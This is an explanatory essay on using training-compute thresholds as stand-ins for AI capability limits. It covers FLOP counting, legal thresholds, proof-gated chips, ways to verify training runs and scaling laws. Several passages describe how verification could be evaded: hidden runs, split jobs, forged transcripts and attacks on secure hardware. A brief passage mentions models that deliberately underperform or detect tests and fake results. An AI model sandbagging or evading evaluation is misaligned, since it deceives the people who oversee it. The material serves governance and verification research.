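# Provable compute limits as stand-ins for AI capability limits

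## What is being substituted for what, and why?

A compute limit is a rule for artificial intelligence that takes effect when the amount of calculation used to make a model passes a set figure. Governments in the European Union and the United States have written such figures into their rules, and some researchers have proposed computer chips that would enforce a limit automatically. The people who write these rules mostly care about what a model can do and what harm it could cause. Nobody can measure that before the model exists, or prove that a finished model lacks some ability. The rules use the amount of calculation as a stand-in for ability because developers can work it out in advance and, under some conditions, outsiders can check it.

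### Counting the arithmetic

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn text into a prediction. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model's weights.

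This total, measured in FLOP, is easily confused with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP/s (operations per second). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed then corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, though real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the rated speed.

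The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used post-training to teach its Llama 3 models to follow instructions, fit them to human preferences and improve particular skills such as coding.

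People disagree about which stages of development should count toward a model's total compute. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the known relationships between compute and performance apply to pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute used, and because so many outside developers fine-tune the same model that recounting each time would be impractical. The second reason has become outdated fastest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts supervised fine-tuning at roughly 1% of pretraining compute for the largest Llama 3 model, but post-training at about 20% of total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to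 reason at length.

For pretraining alone there is a simple estimate, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With N parameters and D training tokens, the compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from counting the operations each parameter requires per token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which finds how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many because it calculates one set of corrections for the weights and another for the values that pass between layers. That adds 4N operations, for a total of 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

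The formula leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the missing term as 6SdL per token, where S is the length of the text the model sees at once, d the width of its internal representation and L the number of layers. In a standard design N is about 12Ld², so the omitted compute is about S/(12d) times the compute counted. For a network 16,000 units wide, that is 4% when it reads 8,000 tokens at a time. At 128,000 tokens it is two thirds, which is too large to ignore, although Meta trained at that length only in a late stage of pretraining. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N means the parameters active on a given token, as in the estimates that *UberWeb* (2026) tabulates for open models.

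Erben and colleagues compared estimates of this kind with estimates based on hardware use for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That is accurate enough for most purposes, because the best-known legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart: 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND in FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
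|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |

Meta's own figure for the 405-billion-parameter model is also 3.8 × 10^25. The European threshold therefore falls between two models of the same family, released together, and both are below the American one. Yet the smaller model, trained with about a sixth of the compute, is not far behind. In Meta's tests it scored 83.6 against the larger model's 87.3 on a broad knowledge exam (MMLU), 68.0 against 73.8 on competition mathematics, and 80.5 against 89.0 on a set of programming problems. This may be partly because Meta used the large model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, a contribution not included in the smaller model's figure of 6.3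 × 10^24.

### From arithmetic to harm

The capability that matters for safety is what a competent person can get a model to do with tools and some effort, which can be much more than the model does when a casual user first asks. Risk is distinct from capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

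Heim and Koessler describe three correlations that are supposed to link training compute to risk. More compute goes with lower loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text. Lower loss goes with more capability, and more capability goes with more risk. They say that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes compute a very crude proxy for risk.

The link from compute to loss is the tightest. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude of compute, with ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowering the loss by about 11%. But the curve is specific to a particular way of building and training models, and a better method has a different curve.

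Loss is a weaker guide to what a model can do. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts average results across many tasks fairly well but predicts the result on any single task poorly. The stock example is arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that smaller versions scored close to zero and that performance then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may well be right, but this offers regulators limited reassurance because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing.

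Equally capable models can pose different risks because risk also depends on factors outside the model. Koessler and colleagues point to how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well prepared the rest of society is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that training compute does not reflect how a model spreads through the economy. The same weights have the same FLOP count whether they are offered through a monitored service or as a free download, but the risk is plainly different.

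Three gaps separate compute from risk, although calling compute a "proxy" for risk suggests only one, and the gaps compound. For illustration, if each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is high by social science standards, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

A rule can apply at different points in this chain, and Koessler and colleagues classify thresholds by where they apply. A risk threshold directly sets how much expected harm is too much. Other industries already use them. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators do not accept a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year. A risk threshold would be the ideal basis for decisions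 about AI, but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably.

One proposal is for companies to use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this type by 2024.

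Compute thresholds are therefore useful in a limited way, for identifying early and cheaply which models need closer scrutiny and some precautions, such as better security. Koessler and colleagues insist that a compute figure should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

### Laws and chips

A law would start from the crudest of the three mostly because of timing. A legal duty needs a trigger that a company can tell it has met, ideally before it has built the model, and a developer planning a large run already knows N and D. Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and for one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect students and small firms.

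Capability tests come later, and they find only what the testers thought to look for. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recalls that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that because tests cannot cover unknown failures, compute should be the trigger and tests should be used only to adjust the threshold over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges the same practical advantages of compute but advises against using it alone.

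The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Recital 111* calls compute one of the relevant approximations for capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on what developers report about themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts training-compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but notes that they do not govern what happens once people start running the model.

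Compute also replaces capability in designs for hardware that enforces rules on the programs it runs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Someone writes a rule in a formal language, and whoever wants to run a program must supply a mathematical proof that it obeys the rule. The chip checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one is quick. A checker for the Metamath proof language needs only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The chip's owner does not have to trust the programmer, or an AI system that wrote both the program and the proof.

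Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this into three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. Their more ambitious examples include household robots and medical diagnosis. What they call low-hanging fruit includes AI hardware that provably works only in a given place, stops after a set time or responds to a remote throttle. Another example is data-centre management software that has to respect legal caps on compute. These requirements concern machines and workloads, and are much easier to write down than "harm", which they explain is vague at the edges and depends on many details of the world.

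A proof-gated chip can enforce only what somebody can prove. "This program performs no more than 10^25 operations" is the kind of claim that can be proved, but "the model this program produces will be no help to a bioterrorist" is not, or not yet. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the insides of language models were too messy for easy formal verification, and they expected verified conventional software to replace neural networks in powerful systems. Developers kept building neural networks, so anyone who wants a proof-gated chip to limit what those networks can do has to pick some provable quantity instead. Training compute is the obvious candidate.

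A compute threshold built into a chip works differently from one in law. The European Commission can designate a model below the legal threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it, and a company above the threshold faces duties rather than a ban. In a chip, the threshold alone determines whether a program runs. This is very close to the use Koessler and colleagues advise against, and it makes every weak step in the inference from compute to capability matter more.

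Using a compute limit as a stand-in for a capability limit raises the reward for exploiting any gap between the two. Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once people are under pressure to meet it as a target. Erben and colleagues expect some of this from compute thresholds, since a threshold at a given FLOP count favours methods that get more capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler are less worried. They argue that a developer can tune a model to do better or worse on a benchmark without changing much else, but cannot cut training compute without losing capability, so long as the algorithms stay the same. They concede that better algorithms weaken the link, but class this as ordinary progress and not as evasion. That distinction may matter in court, but a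 chip enforcing the compute limit would allow the more efficient run either way.

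## Which facts about a training run can be proved, and why not capability?

To verify that a model used less than 10^25 FLOP, an inspector who does not trust the developer needs four things: a count of the operations in the training job, evidence that the job that ran is the one the developer counted, evidence that no other job contributed to the model, and the history of any existing model the developer started from. Counting is easy, and checking a declared job is getting easier, but ruling out other jobs and tracing the starting model are much harder. Still, all four concern events that have already happened on physical machines, which is a large part of why they are easier to establish than what a model could do.

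### What a FLOP claim has to establish

For the count, an inspector can use the 6ND estimate or work from the hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud company could apply to each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that a job achieves. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation and 0.91 × 10^25 at 35%. The job therefore crosses the European threshold at 40% but not at 35%, and the utilisation figure usually comes from the operator.

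A developer can prove that a pretraining program stays below a compute limit. Pretraining repeats the same arithmetic on batches of the same size, so the total number of operations is the number in one step multiplied by the number of steps, and the proof is short. A counter that halts the chip at the limit enforces it even for a program that nobody understands. Designs for proof-gated chips rely on this.

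An inspector can use compute accounting to rule out other jobs in a developer's own data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the developer documents every job its chips ran and shows that none contributed to a forbidden model and that the jobs add up to everything the data centres could have done. The accounts have to be nearly complete. A company with 100,000 H100s has a peak capacity of about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, so a gap of 1.3% is enough to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that showing too few chip-hours remain for a violation is not trivial with most methods of checking.

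Meters outside the chips could narrow the gap, since the operator has less control over them, but power readings narrow it only a little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format.) With the most favourable extra restrictions, it was 5.9%. If that fraction held for the company with 100,000 H100s, a power reading could not rule out about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden computation.

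Electrical readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector to the current a chip draws when it is idle or running a finished model, then used it to flag anything unusual. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. This would be useful at a site whose operator has declared no training, but it does not measure how much training took place at a site that declared some. When run continuously, the detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held and each of 100,000 chips had its own detector, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

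None of this covers chips the inspector does not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator must later produce declared jobs that match it, but it explicitly excludes hidden computers elsewhere. A developer can also split a job between several cloud companies, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that the companies share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a calculation from RAND, an American research organisation, that BLOOM's developers could in theory have disguised the language model's 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

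The best way to deal with hidden chips is probably to track them from the factory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make suitable chips, so a register of who owns each new chip looks feasible. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of older chips, many without the security features that Shavit's scheme needs.

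The history of the starting weights matters because a training run can begin from a model that has already taken a lot of compute to train. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on undisclosed data and then on the declared data. The records of the declared stage could still be accurate. Shavit would require developers to generate their initial weights from a short seed and a known random-number generator, so that an inspector can regenerate them and confirm that training started from scratch. This does not help when a developer openly starts from another company's model, because the total compute then includes that company's training, for which the developer may have no records. A model can also gain ability by training on a teacher model's outputs, without using any of its weights.

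In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the problem for treaties into the accuracy of declarations, undeclared use of known clusters, and undeclared clusters. They judge a verification regime by its weakest part because a sensible cheater will target it. By that standard, a very exact count adds little if nobody can say how many chips the developer has.

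### How strong is the evidence?

A mathematical proof about a program, the kind a proof-gated chip would check, is the strongest assurance available. But it applies to the program as written, and does not show that a chip ran that program and no other.

A cryptographic proof of execution shows that a stated computation gave a stated result. If the proof is zero-knowledge, a developer can convince an inspector of this without revealing the data or the weights. Checking the proof is far faster than repeating the computation, but producing it is very slow. Training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and carries its state from step to step, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of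 VGG-11, an image-recognition network. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a faster one that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about eleven hours to prove.

Proving a small training job is feasible. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves the training of a small add-on to an existing model. Proving each step takes about 17 seconds for the smaller of two versions, so 10,000 steps would take roughly two days. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second on a laptop. Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a finished model's score instead. Faster proofs would still leave the hard parts of a FLOP claim unresolved, because they show that a computation took place, not that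 no others did.

Hardware attestation needs much less computation. A chip that holds a secret key signs a statement about what it ran, and the inspector checks the signature. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a software version in which a signed record ties the code, data, settings and type of chip to one exact model file. The signature establishes who made the statement and which file it concerns, but the truth of the statement depends on the honesty of the signer, or on how well the chip resists attack. Baker and colleagues see reasons to think that people could hack the current secure-computing features of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists repeated successful attacks on SGX, an Intel technology with a similar purpose, and suggests a standard borrowed from nuclear inspection, that a state should not be able to tamper with its own chips without leaving traces.

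### Re-running part of the work

Shavit proposes a way to check a training run by repeating small pieces of it. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and records a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the run's settings, its training data in order, and its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). For every hash inspectors find on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights.

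Inspectors then choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint, train it on the recorded data, and test whether the result is close enough to the later one. The work happens on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the developer's data or weights.

They also need to examine only a sample of chips. In slightly rearranged form, the number is

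s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (T_m / T), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of T_m days, and p is the desired probability of catching a violation. H is the FLOP threshold, a is the FLOP each chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The developer owns C chips, and each chip saves an average of f snapshots per day. The smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time is H/(aT), so H/(aTC) is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The last factor is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot.

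Suppose that the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP, the developer owns 100,000 H100s, and T and T_m are both 30 days. A run that reaches the threshold must then use at least 3,800 of the chips. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, each inspection has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, so 63 inspections a month, or about 770 a year, would give a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

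Weights saved before a run reaches H are not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so the formula's guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. An inspector who wants to catch every run above the legal limit has to set H at half that limit.

Forgery is a more serious problem. Hardware noise makes two runs of the same program diverge, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Researchers have found ways to fake transcripts that pass an earlier version of the test. A developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true transcript and might use more compute on the forgery than on the run. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data before they know which weights the chips will record. It is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training.

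Later work has made forgery harder. A model temporarily overfits to text it has just seen, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shows how an inspector can use this to test whether a checkpoint came from the declared data. Its methods caught all the attacks then known from earlier research. Liu and Sharma object that such methods are poor at detecting extra, undeclared data.

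Liu and Sharma's own system fingerprints the weights at every update and replays a random selection of updates. Random checks are good at catching large frauds. If an inspector replays 1% of updates and a run contains 500 false ones, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. The system slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. However, the practical version depends on disguised software that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or modify. It is therefore a strong audit, but not a proof that someone can check without trusting anything on the trainer's machine.

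*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. These are the ratings that matter most for a FLOP claim.

| Mechanism | What it would help to establish | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | The count for each job | Deployable now |
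| Physical inspection | Which chips are at known sites | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Which jobs are AI training | Deployable now with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Chip registry | That there are no hidden chips | Near-term |
| Attestation with commercial secure hardware | That the declared job ran | Near-term |
| Attestation that can resist a state | That the declared job ran | Requires research |
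| FLOP metering on the chip | The count, without trusting the operator | Requires research |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | That the declared job ran | Requires research |
| Joint cryptographic approval by several parties | That nobody starts an unapproved run | Speculative |

The mechanisms that are ready now depend on honest records, cooperative operators or site visits. H100 chips already contain FLOP counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them, so their counts are weak evidence when an operator is determined to cheat. According to one estimate cited in the taxonomy, secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

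### Why capability is harder

People often cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, as the reason nobody can prove what an AI system is unable to do. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs and not on how its code is written. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

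Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program ever prints instructions for a weapon. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints the instructions. The new program prints them if and only if P stops. The procedure would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

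*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no procedure can decide any non-trivial alignment property of a fully general AI system. The theorem doesn't apply to a limit on operations, because anyone can run a program, count its operations, and check whether it stops before reaching the limit.

But the theorem is a poor argument against proving something about one particular model. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, and leaves open a proof about any one of them. Programmers do prove facts about the behaviour of particular programs. A trained network is also a simpler object than a program in general. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) points out that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so questions about it are decidable, though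 intractable. In principle one could try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 of them. That is hopeless in practice, but it is a problem of cost and not of logic. (A model with tools and unlimited time and memory would be closer to what the theorem covers, though real systems have limits on both.)

The case against proving a capability limit must therefore rest on how hard the ability is to define, how broad the claim is and how much work a proof would take.

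A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody can write one for "can help build a biological weapon". Whether an answer helps depends on the biology and on the reader's knowledge, equipment and other sources. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the programme's two most substantive critics. They object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, while the harms people worry about happen in a world that nobody can model exactly. For example, engineers formally verified part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which gave them assurance about the system's design but not about the landing. A proof about a pathogen's effects would need a model of the human body, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single,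 deliberately simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. This is a fair correction to the critics, but somebody still has to define the harm and model its probability. Other defenders say they would design systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones. They also describe a more modest aim of securing infrastructure, including AI hardware. That is more realistic, but it returns to proving things about compute.

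Even with a good definition of capability, a claim of inability would be hard to prove because it has to cover every prompt, every scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) and every later round of training. For example, a proof that no prompt could make a given set of weights produce a dangerous recipe would not apply to a fine-tuned version of the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

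A guarantee about outputs can be built into a system, much as a counter provides one for FLOP. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes passing every output through a judge and substituting an approved reply whenever the judge rejects one, so that the whole system only gives approved outputs. The judge then needs a definition of harm, and anyone who has the weights can run the network without the judge. A FLOP claim also has to cover a lot, since it includes "no other job contributed". But that part of the claim concerns specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of factories, whereas nothing comparable limits the supply of prompts.

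Proofs can also take too much computation, even when the property is narrow and exact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that verifying simple properties of networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit is in one of two states, and 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. The amount of computation is probably the obstacle most likely to shrink, because a particular network may be easier to verify than the worst case. Better automated provers may also find proofs that people cannot, though they would still need a statement to prove.

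### What tests can show

Without a proof of inability, developers and governments rely on tests, and a test gives a lower bound on capability. Let E be all the ways of using a model on a task, including different prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and let S(e) be the result of one of them. The model's capability is the best result over all of E. Testers can try only a small part of it, E₀, and

max S(e) over E₀ ≤ max S(e) over E

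A model that succeeds at a task has the ability to do it, but failure may only mean that the testers haven't found the right method. Finding better methods is called elicitation, and a later team with better elicitation can overturn a finding of inability without changing the model's weights.

Repeating the same test gives limited assurance. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for that prompt is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and this limit does not apply if the attacker has a better prompt.

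A model may also do badly on purpose, either because its developer arranged it or because the model detects that it is being tested. Baker and colleagues warn that dishonest operators of public AI services might recognise test queries from their wording or internet address and fake the results. Secure hardware can solve part of this problem, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. In principle, such a system can show that a stated model received a stated score, but not that the test was good enough to find what the model can do. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the science of evaluation was so immature that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved.

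A resource proof, by contrast, gives the inspector an upper bound, F ≤ X, if every part of the claim holds. A limit needs an upper bound, but F is training compute. Bounding capability would require a function g such that capability never exceeds g(F), and no theorem provides one. The known relationships between compute and capability come from measurements and hold only for particular training methods. Shavit leaves open which FLOP limit would achieve a rule's purpose, as a question for future work, and so do Baker and colleagues.

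## How closely does training compute track capability?

Training compute is a good guide to which of two models is more capable if one developer trained both with the same methods at about the same time. It is a much poorer guide when the models come from different developers or different years. Compute alone cannot establish whether a model has a particular dangerous skill. Most of the precise evidence concerns models from a single developer.

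### From compute to loss

To measure how loss falls with scale, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited parameters and limited data.

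DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For those values, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of √10, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The predicted loss falls to 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86.

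That is a drop of less than 4% in total loss, though it removes 29% of the loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier figure of 11% came from a curve with no floor. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated Hoffmann's constants in 2024 and got different values, so the formula is more useful for showing how the curve flattens than for forecasting.

Two training runs with the same FLOP count can end with different losses, because parameter count (N) and token count (D) enter the formula separately. But the difference can be small even when the models differ greatly in size. An 8-billion-parameter model, about one-ninth the size of Chinchilla, would see about 12 trillion tokens if trained with the same compute. The formula puts its loss at 1.95, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla, so it would predict text almost as well.

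### From loss to test scores

Loss is an average over ordinary text, whereas a test score depends on a model's answers to particular questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied the steps between the two in five families of fairly small models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. When the result was the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer, about 90% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a correlation above 0.75. The share fell to about 40% when they counted only the probability given to the listed answers, so that the correct answer competed with the wrong ones. It fell further when they marked each answer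 right or wrong.

A model's score on multiple-choice questions depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one, and scaling laws for loss don't predict the former. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 3% and the most tempting wrong answer 2%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model might give these answers 4% and 5%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

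Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models and used them to predict how two larger models, of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight tasks. They predicted the loss on the correct answers from N and D, using a formula of the same form as Hoffmann's, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times the compute of the largest small run. On four tasks the predictions for both models were within two points, and the average error across all eight was about four points. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D gave an average error of more than 30 points.

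A team at Apple had more success with a single step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about two points. It was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics problems. Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step methods are less accurate because the errors of each step compound. They may be right, but they extended their curves by a factor of only 6.7 in compute, so their test was much easier than the ladder's. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 250 times less than the European threshold.

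Both teams were predicting the scores of models they had trained themselves, on data they had chosen, before any post-training. A regulator deals with models from many developers, nearly all post-trained in different ways. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied thousands of such models, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models at a given pretraining compute should fall below, then checked whether models from the next period also fell below it.

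On four of the benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On competition mathematics, the curve kept rising, so the score attainable with the same compute increased over time. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves fitted to all the data give an attainable score of 54% on competition mathematics and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The stability on the other benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds, because each period after the first lasted only three months. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well, missing by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Zhang and colleagues' check on newer models is more persuasive. Models released up to March 2026 mostly stayed below the curves fitted to older ones, again with mathematics as the main exception.

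### Comparing developers and years

Different developers report results on different tests, and most tests become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

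score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. (C does not stand for compute here.) The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, all at once.

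Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. It includes only models with at least four benchmark results. *Messier* (2026) provides some independent support for the ranking. It fitted a similar scale to a separate collection of test results, and its ordering of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI.

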